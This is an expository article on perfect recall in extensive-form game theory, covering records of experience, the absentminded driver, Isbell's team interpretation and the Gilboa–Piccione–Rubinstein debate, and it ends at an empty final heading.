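# Perfect recall in extensive-form games: the definition, what follows from it, and the dispute over what it describes

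## How does a game tree represent what a player knows?

In game theory, a player in a game that unfolds over several moves has perfect recall if the information at each of their moves preserves everything they earlier knew and did. Most of the theory of sequential games assumes perfect recall. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein noted in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) that traditional game theory had excluded games without it, and their paper started a long argument about what such games mean.

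Perfect recall is a property of a mathematical object, the extensive-form game, or game tree, although its name suggests psychology. A game tree specifies who moves when, what that player can do and knows at that point, and what each player gets at the end.

### A small card game

In one two-player game, chance deals player 1 a card that is high or low with equal probability. Player 1 looks at it and either folds, which ends the game and costs player 1 a dollar, or bets. After a bet, player 2, who has not seen the card, writes "accept" or "decline" on a slip of paper and lays it face down. Player 1 then either leaves the stake single or doubles it, without seeing the slip. The players then turn over the card and the slip. If player 2 declined, player 1 collects one dollar from player 2 whatever the card and the stake. If player 2 accepted, player 1 wins the stake from player 2 with a high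 card and loses it to player 2 with a low one. The stake is two dollars if single and four if doubled.

A history is a sequence of actions from the start of the game. The empty sequence, before the deal, is a history, and so are (high), (high, bet) and (high, bet, accept). In Piccione and Rubinstein's formal model, the histories form a finite set with one closure rule: if the sequence (a₁, …, aₖ) belongs to the set, so does (a₁, …, aₖ₋₁), the same sequence without its last action. This rule makes the set a tree. Each history leads to one node, and only one path reaches that node. Many writers use "history" and "node" interchangeably, including Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*.

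The card game has nineteen histories. Ten are terminal, meaning that no action can follow. Two of these end with a fold and eight with a choice of stake. Every terminal history has a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much the player values that ending. Here the payoffs are in dollars, so (high, bet, accept, double) gives player 1 four dollars and player 2 minus four. A player compares gambles over endings by their expected payoffs. Each of the other nine histories belongs to whoever moves next. Six belong to player 1, two to player 2, and the empty history to chance. Chance takes its actions with fixed probabilities and has no payoffs or plans.

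### Information sets

So far the tree describes the game from the point of view of an omniscient observer, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger put it in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*. The players see less, so the modeller sorts the histories at which a player moves into information sets. An information set is a set of histories at which the same player moves and which that player cannot tell apart. Every history at which a player moves belongs to exactly one information set. The card game has five information sets.

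| Histories in the set | Who moves | What the mover knows | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (high) | Player 1 | The card is high | Fold, bet |
| (low) | Player 1 | The card is low | Fold, bet |
| (high, bet), (low, bet) | Player 2 | Player 1 has bet | Accept, decline |
| (high, bet, accept), (high, bet, decline) | Player 1 | The card is high and player 1 has bet | Single, double |
| (low, bet, accept), (low, bet, decline) | Player 1 | The card is low and player 1 has bet | Single, double |

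In *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) suggest thinking of an information set as a signal that the player receives on reaching it. Player 2's signal is only that player 1 has bet.

Player 2 may still have a belief about the card. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to bet with every high card and with one low card in three. The probability that player 1 has a high card and bets is then 1/2, and the probability that player 1 has a low card and bets is 1/6, so after a bet player 2 should believe that the card is high with probability 3/4. A different guess about player 1's habits would change this belief but not the information set, because the set represents only what player 2 can rule out for certain.

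All histories in an information set must offer the same actions. If the rules let player 1 double only when player 2 had accepted, player 1 could learn what is on the slip at the second move by seeing whether doubling was an option. A correct tree would then have to put the two histories in separate information sets. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger likewise require that players not be able to deduce their position from the choices available to them. A player who cannot tell two histories apart also has to do the same thing at both, which is possible only if the action exists at both.

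### Three kinds of strategy

A pure strategy is a rule that fixes one action for each of a player's information sets. Player 1 moves at six histories with two actions at each, so a player 1 who saw everything could choose among 2⁶ = 64 rules. But player 1 must take the same action at every history in an information set, and so cannot plan to double if the slip reads "accept" and stay single if it reads "decline". The six histories form four information sets with two actions each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pure strategies. Player 2 has one information set and two pure strategies. In general, the number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets (Leyton-Brown and Wright, *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*, lecture slides).

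One of the sixteen strategies is to bet and then double with a high card, and to fold a low card but double with it at the second move. The last instruction is never used, because a player who folds every low card never gets to a second move with one. The strategy includes it because, as Piccione and Rubinstein remind their readers, a strategy by definition covers even the histories that it prevents. Strategies that differ only in such unused instructions always lead to the same play, so Carminati and colleagues leave those instructions blank. This reduces the sixteen strategies to nine distinct plans, since with each of the two cards player 1 can fold, bet and stay single, or bet and double.

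A player can randomize in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one pure strategy at random before play begins and follows it to the end. Player 1 has sixteen pure strategies in the card game, so it takes fifteen numbers to describe a mixed strategy, since the sixteen probabilities must add up to one. With a behavioral strategy, the player draws an action at random, separately, each time they reach an information set. Player 1 has four information sets with two actions at each, so four numbers are enough. For every mixed strategy in the card game, player 1 has a behavioral strategy that gives the same probabilities of outcomes, whatever the other player does. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that the same holds for any player with perfect recall.

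### Perfect information and perfect recall

A game has perfect information if every information set holds a single history, so that whoever moves knows everything that has happened. Chess is the usual example. Leyton-Brown and Wright name cribbage, poker and Scrabble as games without perfect information, because they hide some actions by players, by chance, or by both.

The card game fails it too, at three of its five information sets, yet both players have perfect recall. At the second move player 1 does not know what player 2 wrote, but has not forgotten it, having never known it. Player 1 did know the card and had bet, and the information sets for the second move reflect both facts: histories with a high card and histories with a low card lie in different sets, and all of them contain the bet. Player 2 moves only once, so has nothing earlier to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) makes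 the same point more generally, that histories can look alike to a player with a flawless memory when another player or chance has made a move that the player did not see.

The reverse case, perfect information without perfect recall, cannot arise, because a player who always knows the exact history also knows their own part in it.

The card game no longer has perfect recall if player 1 looks at the card, bets, and then forgets which card it was. The two information sets for the second move then merge into one with four histories. Piccione and Rubinstein describe imperfect recall as a situation in which an information set includes histories that are incompatible with something the player knew before. Here, a player 1 who saw a high card is in a set that contains (low, bet, accept).

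Player 1 has three information sets and eight pure strategies left. The missing strategies are those that treat the two cards differently at the second move. A player 1 who remembers the card can bet on both cards and double only on a high one. This averages one dollar a game, because player 1 collects a dollar if player 2 declines and averages (4 − 2)/2 = 1 if player 2 accepts. A forgetful player 1 can guarantee an average of only 60 cents, whether player 2 accepts or declines, by always betting on a high card, betting on a low card three times in five, and always doubling. Such a player cannot guarantee more, because player 2 can hold the average to 60 cents by accepting two times in five.

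### Kuhn, Isbell and the player as a team

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a formal account of sequential games in 1944, in which each node was the set of outcomes still possible at that point in play. Kuhn's 1953 paper *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* used the more familiar picture, a graph whose nodes are decision points, and introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall. Kuhn defined perfect recall with a formal condition, but also explained it in ordinary language. In a sentence that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger quote, he wrote that players are "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" whatever they knew at their earlier moves and all the choices they made there. In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2021) question how rules could stop anyone from remembering.

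Four years later John Isbell offered a reading of imperfect recall in which nobody forgets anything. As Piccione and Rubinstein report it, Isbell's "player" is an organisation of many agents who share interests and act on different occasions. Head office gives each agent instructions, and together these instructions are the organisation's strategy. The organisation can have imperfect recall because its agents cannot tell one another what they have seen and done, or because head office has to keep the instructions simple and so gives the same ones for different situations.

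Gimbert and colleagues give an example that uses a fair die with faces 0, 1 and 2. After the roll, Alice picks heads or tails, then Bob does, and neither sees the die or the other's choice. They win together if their sides match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. If the tree treats them as a single player, "the team", that player chooses a side and then chooses again without knowing its first choice. In another version, Alice can tell a 2 from the other two faces while Bob still sees nothing, so the team also loses information about the die between its two moves. In both versions, the team's best chance of winning is 2/3, which it gets by always matching. Neither Alice nor Bob can tell 0 from 1, so they play the same way on both faces and win on only one of them.

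Researchers now often study these games because a forgetful player can represent a team. Carminati and colleagues treat a contest between two teams and a contest between two forgetful players as the same mathematical problem, and mention bridge as an example. Bridge partners hold different cards and may not discuss them. A partnership regarded as a single player therefore knows one hand when one partner is to move and forgets it when the other is. For a team, a mixed strategy is one that the teammates coordinate before the game starts, while a behavioral strategy is one in which each teammate randomises alone.

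## How do Osborne and Rubinstein define perfect recall?

In their textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), the economists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein define perfect recall by comparing the different ways in which a player can arrive at the same information set. For each player i and each history h they form the player's record, written Xᵢ(h). The record lists the information sets that player i has met along h and the actions that player i took at them, in order. By Definition 203.3 of the book, a game has perfect recall if, for every player i,

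Xᵢ(h) = Xᵢ(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set of player i.

Halpern and Pass (2022) say in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that a player with perfect recall reaches any two nodes in the same information set by going through the same sequence of information sets and playing the same actions. Schlegel and Sun (2025), who follow the textbook's definitions in *Conditional Recall*, explain that when h and h′ are in the same information set, such a player cannot tell them apart even by going back over everything experienced in the game so far. If the two records of experience differed, a player who remembered them could tell the histories apart, so a player who still cannot must have forgotten something.

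In their 1997 paper on imperfect recall, Piccione and Rubinstein took their formal model, including this definition, from the textbook. Their doubts concern what a game tree means when perfect recall fails.

### Building a record

A record starts as an empty list and grows as one follows the history from the beginning of the game. Each time player i moves, the information set and the chosen action go onto the end of the list. Moves by chance and by other players add nothing. If ∅ is the empty history and I(h) is the information set that contains h, the rule has three parts:

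- Xᵢ(∅) is empty.
- If player i moves at h and takes action a, then Xᵢ(h, a) is Xᵢ(h) with I(h) and a added at the end.
- If anyone else moves at h, then Xᵢ(h, a) = Xᵢ(h).

In the card game, let H₁ and L₁ be player 1's information sets at the first move, when the card is high and low respectively, and let H₂ and L₂ be the corresponding sets at the second move. Let W be the information set in which player 2 writes on the slip. In the history (high, bet, accept, double), chance first deals a high card, and both players' records stay empty. Player 1 bets, which makes player 1's record (H₁, bet). Player 2 accepts, which makes player 2's record (W, accept) and leaves player 1's unchanged. Player 1 then doubles, and player 1's record becomes (H₁, bet, H₂, double).

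The word "high" does not appear in that record, because chance dealt the card. But the record includes H₁, which player 1 can reach only with a high card, so the card can be inferred from it. A record therefore covers what a player knew as well as what the player did. It does not reflect player 2's answer, which player 1 never saw.

| Information set | History | Record of the player who moves |
|---|---|---|
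| H₁ | (high) | empty |
| L₁ | (low) | empty |
| W | (high, bet) | empty |
| W | (low, bet) | empty |
| H₂ | (high, bet, accept) | (H₁, bet) |
| H₂ | (high, bet, decline) | (H₁, bet) |
| L₂ | (low, bet, accept) | (L₁, bet) |
| L₂ | (low, bet, decline) | (L₁, bet) |

Three information sets contain more than one history. Within each of these sets, all the histories have the same record, so both players have perfect recall.

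In the version where player 1 forgets the card, H₂ and L₂ become a single information set M. Two of the four histories in M have the record (H₁, bet) and the other two have (L₁, bet), so the condition fails for player 1. It still holds for player 2, but Carminati and colleagues call a game one of imperfect recall if the condition fails for even one player.

Histories in the same information set must have the same record, but histories with the same record may lie in different information sets. For example, player 1's record is empty at both (high) and (low), but player 1 can tell them apart by looking at the card. Perfect recall therefore rules out forgetting but allows a player to learn new things at any point.

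With perfect recall, therefore, all histories in an information set share the same record. This lets Carminati and colleagues identify a player's whole record by its last information set and action, so "doubled at H₂" stands for (H₁, bet, H₂, double). The shorthand does not work for the player who forgets the card, because "doubled at M" could end either of two records.

### Where the record stops

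Writers disagree about whether a player's record should include the current information set. The rule above leaves it out, so player 1's record at (high, bet, accept) is (H₁, bet), without H₂. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) and *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014) also leave it out. Piccione and Rubinstein, who call the record the player's "experience" and write it exp(h), end it with the current information set, so player 1's record at the same point is (H₁, bet, H₂).

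The choice doesn't affect which games have perfect recall. The longer record is the shorter one with I(h) added at the end. The definition compares only histories in the same information set, and I(h) is the same for all of these. So the longer records are equal exactly when the shorter ones are.

*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) also ends the record with the current information set, and points out that two histories with the same record must then be in the same information set, because the last item names it. Perfect recall is the converse, that two histories in the same information set have the same record. The longer record therefore makes the definition easier to state, since a player has perfect recall if two histories share an information set exactly when they share a record.

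### Three trees that fail the condition

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate imperfect recall with three small single-player trees. The definition uses only histories and information sets, not payoffs, but payoffs affect how the player should plan.

In the forgotten-move tree, the player chooses L or R, and then chooses l or r without remembering the first choice. Suppose the player gets 2 for R followed by r, 1 for L followed by l, and 0 for the other two combinations. The first information set, d₁, contains only the empty history. The second, d₂, contains (L) and (R). The record is (d₁, L) at history (L) and (d₁, R) at history (R), so the two records differ only in the action.

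In the example with the three-sided die, Alice and Bob's team forgets in the same way when neither of them sees the die. Bob's information set then contains six histories, one for each combination of die face and Alice's choice. The team's record is "Alice chose heads" in three of them and "Alice chose tails" in the other three. If Alice can tell a 2 from the other faces, the six histories have four different records, because Alice could have been in either of two information sets and chosen either side in each.

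The match-nature tree, named by Halpern and Pass, begins with a chance move, left or right with probability 1/2 each. The player sees it and can stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets the chance move and must choose L or R. After left, L yields 3 and R yields −6. After right, L yields −2 and R yields 4. The player therefore does best to match a chance move they no longer remember. Let x₁ be the information set after left and x₂ the one after right. The final information set contains the histories (left, continue) and (right, continue), whose records are (x₁, continue) and (x₂, continue). This time the player took the same action on both routes, but in different information sets.

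Schlegel and Sun get a tree of this shape from an imaginary pill that makes its user forget. In their example, player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees the choice and may then take the pill. If player 2 takes it, the histories in which player 1 chose A and those in which player 1 chose B fall into one information set. Player 2's records of these histories differ because player 2 took the pill at a different information set after A than after B. Player 1's move replaces the chance move here, and the forgetting is voluntary.

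The third tree is the absentminded driver. The driver is on a motorway with two exits and wants to take the second, which leads home and has a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one. The only information set, d, contains the empty history, at the first exit, and the history (continue), at the second. The record is empty at the first exit and (d, continue) at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein use longer records and write these as (d₁) and (d₁, B, d₁), where B means continuing.

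The driver's records differ in length. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest thinking of the seventeenth exit to make the story more realistic. If the driver could not tell seventeen exits apart, the information set would contain seventeen histories, and the records would range from the empty list to one in which "d, continue" appears sixteen times.

| Tree | Histories in the same information set | Their records | What differs |
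|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten-move | (L) and (R) | (d₁, L) and (d₁, R) | The action taken |
| Match-nature | (left, continue) and (right, continue) | (x₁, continue) and (x₂, continue) | The earlier information set |
| Absentminded driver | ∅ and (continue) | empty and (d, continue) | The length |

Only the driver is absentminded, because only in the driver's tree can a single play pass through the same information set more than once. The record is longer at each later visit, so histories in the same information set have different records. Absentmindedness therefore always violates perfect recall.

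### Sorting the failures

Ayres (1998), in *Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection*, turns the three examples into general categories by splitting each record into the sequence of information sets the player has met and the sequence of actions the player has taken. Only the actions differ in the forgotten-move tree, only the information sets differ in the match-nature tree, and both differ in the driver's tree. A player's recall can also fail in more than one way in the same game. Ayres reproduces a tree from Isbell's 1957 paper in which player 1 starts by choosing A, B or C. After C, player 1 cannot tell whether the game has only just started. At another information set, player 1 knows that the first choice was A or B but not which.

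Ayres's categories depend on how the modeller names the actions. Ayres counts a player as absentminded if an action available at an information set already appears in one of the player's action sequences there. If the second choice in the forgotten-move tree were also between L and R, with capitals, the player would be absentminded by this test, although no play reaches d₂ twice. Using different names everywhere avoids that mistake, but then "continue after left" and "continue after right" would be different actions, and the match-nature tree would also count as a failure to recall actions. Osborne and Rubinstein's definition avoids both problems because a record keeps each action together with the information set where the player took it, so renaming the actions at an information set never changes which records are equal.

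Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, instead divides perfect recall into three requirements: players do not forget what they did, they do not forget what they knew, and their information sets have a definite order in time. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add that the three are independent. The forgotten-move tree violates the first requirement, and the match-nature tree violates the second. Schlegel and Sun explain the third by saying that an information set J comes after an information set I if some history in J extends some history in I. For the order to be definite, this relation must be transitive, and no information set may come after itself. The driver's information set comes after itself, so it violates the third requirement.

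The order can also break down without absentmindedness. Suppose an examiner tosses a coin to decide whether a candidate gets question A or question B first. The candidate answers both, yes or no, and on reading a question cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. The information set for question A contains one history in which A came first, where the record is empty, and two in which the candidate has already answered B, with yes or with no. The records differ in length, as the driver's do, so perfect recall fails. But the candidate never answers the same question twice, and so is not absentminded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense. In Schlegel and Sun's terms, A comes after B and B comes after A, but A never comes after A, so the relation is not transitive.

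Informal descriptions often blur this distinction. Ayres describes absentmindedness as being unable to recall whether one has already moved, and Battigalli and Generoso describe it similarly, but both descriptions fit the candidate as well as the driver. Schlegel and Sun give a practical example of an uncertain order, in which someone who sends transactions to a blockchain does not know in what order the network will process them.

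### Time and other players' moves

The definition does not require a player to know how many actions have been taken. The standard example is Selten's horse, a three-player game named after Reinhard Selten and the shape of its usual drawing. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2005) include it among their examples of imperfect information. Player 1 goes down or across. If player 1 goes across, player 2 also goes down or across, and if both go across, the game ends. If either goes down, player 3 chooses between two actions without knowing which of them did. Player 3's information set therefore contains (down), a history of length 1, and (across, down), a history of length 2.

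Player 3 does not know whether player 2 has moved, and so does not know whether one action or two have come before. But player 3 has not moved at either history, so both records are empty and perfect recall holds. Players 1 and 2 also move at most once, and any player who never moves more than once in a play has perfect recall, since all their records are empty. Histories in the same information set can differ in length by more than they do in Selten's horse. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, assumes perfect recall throughout and gives an example in which an information set contains one history of three actions and another of one.

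The driver and player 3 are both unsure how many actions have come before, but the driver has lost count of their own actions, while player 3 doesn't know how many the other players have taken. Perfect recall guarantees only that players know how many times they themselves have moved, because equal records have equal length.

Whether the examination has perfect recall depends on which player makes each move. If the tree and information sets stay the same but one candidate answers question A and another answers question B, both records are always empty and the game has perfect recall. Neither candidate knows whether the other has already answered. In Selten's horse, inserting a forced move after player 1 goes down would give both of player 3's histories length 2, so player 3 would know how many moves had been made. No such change is possible in the examination, because A has to come before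 B in some plays and after it in others.

Some writers therefore assume separately that players can keep track of time. Carminati and colleagues consider only "timeable" games, which they describe as games where every player knows, at each move, how many actions have been played. Battigalli and Generoso start with multistage games, where players always know how many stages have passed, before turning to games in general. Either assumption rules out absentmindedness, because two histories on the same path differ in length and a player who knows the count can tell them apart. Neither guarantees perfect recall. In the forgotten-move tree both histories at the second choice have length 1, and in the match-nature tree both histories at the final choice have length 2, so knowing the count doesn't help the player distinguish them.

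The definition also compares records only at a player's own moves, so it allows a player to forget everything after their last move. The record excludes what a player sees while others are moving, unless it affects the information set at the player's next move.

The model also assumes that every player knows the whole tree, and so knows from the start which actions could ever become available. Foo and Schipper (2025) study games with unawareness, in which a player may not have thought of some of the actions. Such a game consists of several trees, some less detailed than others, and a player's information set at a node of one tree may consist of nodes in a less detailed tree. The definition of perfect recall is more complicated for these games because players can discover new actions as they play.

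## Why can a player with perfect recall never meet the same information set twice?

The absentminded driver has a longer record at the second exit than at the first. In any tree, a player's record is longer when a play returns to an information set than it was on the first visit. Perfect recall requires the player's record to be the same at every node in an information set, so a player with perfect recall can never return to one.

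### The proof

Suppose that h′ and h both lie in player i's information set I, and that h consists of h′ followed by at least one more action.

- Player i moves at h′. If a is the next action in h, the record just after it is Xᵢ(h′) with I and a added at the end.
- Later moves can add entries to a record but never remove any. So Xᵢ(h) begins with the whole of Xᵢ(h′), continues with I and a, and may go on from there.
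- Xᵢ(h) therefore contains at least one more action than Xᵢ(h′), and the two records cannot be equal. With perfect recall they would have to be, because h and h′ lie in the same information set.

In the driver's tree, h′ is the empty history and h is (B), where B means continuing. In Piccione and Rubinstein's notation, the record is (d₁) at the first exit and (d₁, B, d₁) at the second. The second record starts with the first and adds an action and another visit to d₁.

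The proof compares only lengths, so it requires much less than perfect recall. For example, a driver who remembered only how many exits they had passed would not be absentminded.

### A fixed place in the order

With perfect recall, every history in an information set contains the same number of the player's own moves. In the card game, this number is 0 for H₁ and L₁ and 1 for H₂ and L₂. If a play passes through I and later through J, the player has moved at I before reaching J, so J has the larger number. No other play can reach J before I, because that would give I the larger number. The same reasoning rules out longer loops, such as A before B in one play, B before C in another, and C before A in a third.

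All histories in J share one record, so if that record contains I and the action a, every route to J passes through I and takes a there. A player's information sets and actions can therefore be drawn as a diagram, with each information set attached to the last action in its record. Branches in this diagram can split but never merge. In the card game, H₂ is attached to "bet" at H₁, and L₂ is attached to "bet" at L₁. Player 1's diagram consists of two separate trees because chance deals the card before player 1's first move.

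Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger proved that this tree structure is equivalent to perfect recall. They represent each choice (an action at a particular information set) by the set of complete plays that include it. A player has perfect recall exactly when any two of their choices that share a play are nested, one inside the other. In the card game, four plays include "bet" at H₁, since player 2 can accept or decline and player 1 can then stay single or double. Only two plays include "double" at H₂, and both are among those four, so "double" at H₂ lies inside "bet" at H₁.

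The nesting fails if player 1 forgets the card, so that H₂ and L₂ merge into M. Four plays then include "double" at M, two with a high card and two with a low one. The two high-card plays also include "bet" at H₁, but neither choice's set of plays contains the other's, because "double" at M also occurs in plays with a low card and "bet" at H₁ also occurs in plays where the stake stays single.

### Forgetting without revisits

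A player who never meets the same information set twice may still lack perfect recall. In the match-nature tree, no play meets an information set twice. The order is also fixed, since the final information set always comes after exactly one earlier move by the player. But the player forgets the chance move, so the final set can be reached by two different actions, continuing after left and continuing after right.

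A player's information sets can also lack a fixed order even if the player never meets the same one twice. The examination candidate, for example, does not know whether question A came before question B. Piccione and Rubinstein have a similar tree in which the player may stop early. Chance first chooses L, which leads to information set d₂, or R, which leads to d₁. At either one the player can stop or continue, and continuing leads to the other information set, where the player again stops or continues.

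| Information set | Histories in it | Player's record |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (R) | empty |
| d₁ | (L, B) | (d₂, B) |
| d₂ | (L) | empty |
| d₂ | (R, B) | (d₁, B) |

No play reaches d₁ or d₂ twice. But d₁ comes first after R and second after L, so the number of earlier moves is not fixed, and perfect recall fails.

As in the examination, perfect recall returns if the two information sets belong to different players. *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Actions* (Streufert 2012) describes two spies racing to recover a document from a safe deposit box. Chance decides who arrives first, and neither spy knows whether the other has already been there. Whoever gets there first can take the document and leave a bomb for the other. On reaching the box, each spy can open it or blow up the bank without looking inside.

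### From Kuhn's ban to Isbell's nonlinear games

Hillas and Kvasov explain in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* that Kuhn's definition of an extensive-form game required that no play meet an information set more than once, whether or not the players have perfect recall. Selten's 1975 definition had the same requirement. Under these definitions, the match-nature tree is a game without perfect recall, but the absentminded driver's tree is not an extensive-form game.

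Isbell dropped the requirement in 1957. He called games that satisfy it linear and used "nonlinear" for the wider class in which a play may return to an information set. This gives three classes, each wider than the one before: games with perfect recall, linear games, and nonlinear games. Steve Alpern studied the widest class in 1988 under the name "repetitive games", and Piccione and Rubinstein's term "absentmindedness" later became the usual one. Hillas and Kvasov point out that writers normally call a whole game linear or nonlinear, although it might be better to apply the distinction to each player separately, since one player can be absentminded while the others are not.

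Allowing revisits makes some outcomes impossible to reach with pure strategies, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger mention. To get home, the driver has to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. A pure strategy fixes one action for the driver's only information set, so the driver either leaves at the first exit or ends up at the motel.

Every tree with a revisit has an outcome that no pure strategy produces, as long as each information set offers at least two actions. If a player chooses one action at the first visit and a different one at the second, no pure strategy produces that play, because a pure strategy specifies only one action for each information set. Without revisits, a play requires at most one action at each information set, so a pure strategy can specify all of them. The driver's tree has a revisit, and tossing a coin at each exit can help because the driver has no other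 way of getting home.

### Choices as sets of plays

In Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's own framework, revisits are impossible even without a separate rule against them. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, they treat each node as a set of outcomes, each corresponding to one complete play. A choice is also a set of outcomes, and their rules require that two different choices at the same information set share no outcomes.

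The driver has three possible outcomes: w₁, the disastrous area; w₂, home; and w₃, the motel.

| Node | Still possible | After leaving | After continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | w₁, w₂, w₃ | w₁ | w₂, w₃ |
| Second exit | w₂, w₃ | w₂ | w₃ |

If the driver cannot tell the exits apart, leaving must be the same choice at both exits, and that choice must contain w₁ and w₂. Continuing must also be the same choice at both exits, and it must contain w₂ and w₃. A driver who gets home has continued once and left once, so both choices contain w₂, and the rule forbids this overlap.

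The argument works for every single-player tree with a revisit. The action that leads from the first visit to the second still allows every outcome that can follow the second visit, including those reached by a different action there. With several players, the rule against overlap does not always exclude revisits. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite a two-player game with a revisit that satisfies this rule but violates another of theirs, which requires the choices made at a node to lead together to one of the nodes immediately after it. The match-nature and forgotten-move trees satisfy both rules, so the framework allows other kinds of forgetting.

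How much this proves about the driver depends on what a choice is. In Osborne and Rubinstein's model, a player at an information set picks an action, such as continuing, and the same action can lead to different places from different histories. The model allows the drive home to belong to more than one action. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger object that this blurs the difference between nodes and outcomes. On their reading, the merged choice to continue would consist of the motel and the second exit, and the second exit would count only as a step towards the motel, even though the driver can also get home from there. Their objection is a good reason not to describe the driver's options as sets of outcomes, but it does not show that nobody could be in the driver's position.

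Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, makes a similar distinction between absentmindedness as a phenomenon and the formal models of it. Rapsch extends the sets-of-outcomes approach to games with more general kinds of chance and proves that in these games, too, no play can visit an information set twice. Rapsch calls this the "Heraclitus property", presumably after the saying that nobody steps into the same river twice. But Rapsch sees no contradiction in the driver's story and holds that the framework can describe it with a different tree.

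### Dropping the order of actions

Streufert rules out revisits to simplify notation. A history lists actions in order, but Streufert shows that the unordered set of those actions is usually enough to identify a node. He gives different names to actions at different information sets, so an action's name also identifies the information set where the player took it.

The set of actions determines their order even in the spies' tree, where either spy can arrive first, because the set includes chance's move. If the set is "spy 2 is first", "spy 1 opens the box" and "spy 2 opens the box", only one order is possible. Streufert's general principle is that if two actions can occur in either order, some earlier action must have settled which comes first, and that action is in the set too.

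Revisits are the exception, because a player can then take the same action twice and a set cannot contain anything twice. In the driver's tree, (continue) is the second exit and (continue, continue) is the motel, but as sets both are {continue}. Home becomes the set {continue, leave}, but each node in Streufert's trees must have exactly one last action, meaning an action whose removal leaves another node of the tree. Home has two, because removing "leave" gives {continue}, the second exit, and removing "continue" gives {leave}, the disastrous area.

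Streufert proves that there are no other exceptions among games in which every play is finite. Every such game without absentmindedness corresponds to exactly one game whose nodes are sets, and the reverse also holds. He calls the absence of absentmindedness "agent recall" and notes that it is weaker than perfect recall. He describes the exclusion of absentminded players as the only drawback of his notation, and does not argue that games with such players make no sense.

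### Gilboa's two agents

The economist Itzhak Gilboa argues that decision problems "can and should be formulated" so that no path meets an information set more than once. His paper *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) responds to Piccione and Rubinstein's observation that the driver may want to change plans at an exit without having learned anything new or changed preferences. In Gilboa's view, this requirement follows from classical decision theory, and the paradox arises because the model violates some of the theory's basic, often implicit, assumptions.

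His alternative replaces the driver with two agents who want the same thing. Chance decides with equal probability which agent acts at the first exit, and if that agent continues, the other acts at the second. Neither agent knows which exit they are at when they act. The tree has the same shape as the one with the spies, and each agent has one information set and moves at most once. Rapsch constructs a formal version and proves that it has perfect recall.

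The chance move is needed to ensure that neither agent acts twice while keeping both uncertain about which exit they are at. Assigning a separate agent to each information set would not help, because the driver has only one information set, so the same agent would still act at both exits. Assigning one agent to the first exit and another to the second would prevent either from acting twice, but each would then know where they were.

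Suppose that one agent leaves the motorway with probability q whenever they act. The other agent can compare two plans:

- Always leaving gives an average payoff of 2 − 2q. Half the time this agent acts first and gets 0. The other half, the game reaches this agent only if the first one continued, which has probability 1 − q, and leaving then gives 4.
- Always continuing gives 1 + q. When this agent is first, the average is 4q + (1 − q). When this agent is second, it is 1 − q, because the agents get 1 if both continue and 0 if the first one left.

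The plans are equally good when q = 1/3. If both agents leave with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one in which both use the same strategy. Their average payoff is 4/3. Before setting out, the original driver would also choose to leave with probability 1/3.

But the game also has equilibria in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. If one agent always continues, q is 0 and the other does best by always leaving, for an average payoff of 2 instead of 1. If one agent always leaves, q is 1 and the other does best by always continuing. Half the time, the agent who leaves acts first and the payoff is 0. The other half, the agent who continues acts first, the other leaves at the second exit, and they get home for a payoff of 4.

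In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to several critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out that the original driver cannot achieve this payoff. To do so, the driver would have to act differently at the two exits every time, without knowing which was which. The agents can achieve it because they are different people and can have different strategies. Isbell's head office could do the same by instructing one agent to leave and the other to continue. Gilboa's game therefore allows a kind of coordination that the driver lacks, so it is not just the driver's problem in new notation.

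Piccione and Rubinstein also reject Gilboa's claim that describing players as separate agents is appropriate for every dynamic game. Under that description, the driver by definition can't control at one exit what happens at the next. The paradox depends on the driver possibly having that control, so it unsurprisingly disappears. Their main criticism, however, is of Gilboa's claim to have found the correct model. Most game theorists think a game describes a physical situation, and others think it describes how the players see their situation. Piccione and Rubinstein think the two-agent game does neither. They find it hard to believe that a driver would think of themselves as two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given.

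This is a strong criticism of the claim that Gilboa's formulation is the only correct one, but the formulation can still be useful, because some situations do involve two people who do not know which of them is acting first. The economist Barton Lipman took a similar position in *More Absentmindedness* (1997), questioning the assumption, common to much of the debate, that there is one true way to model the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with him.

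People can play Gilboa's two-agent version in a laboratory because nobody has to forget anything. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard experimental methods cannot make people absentminded, or control for whether they are. When Huck and Müller repeatedly and randomly assigned participants new partners, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the driver's original plan. Two people who stayed together might instead have settled into the better-paid equilibrium, in which one always leaves and the other always continues.

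## Do the classical definitions agree, and do they hold for infinite games?

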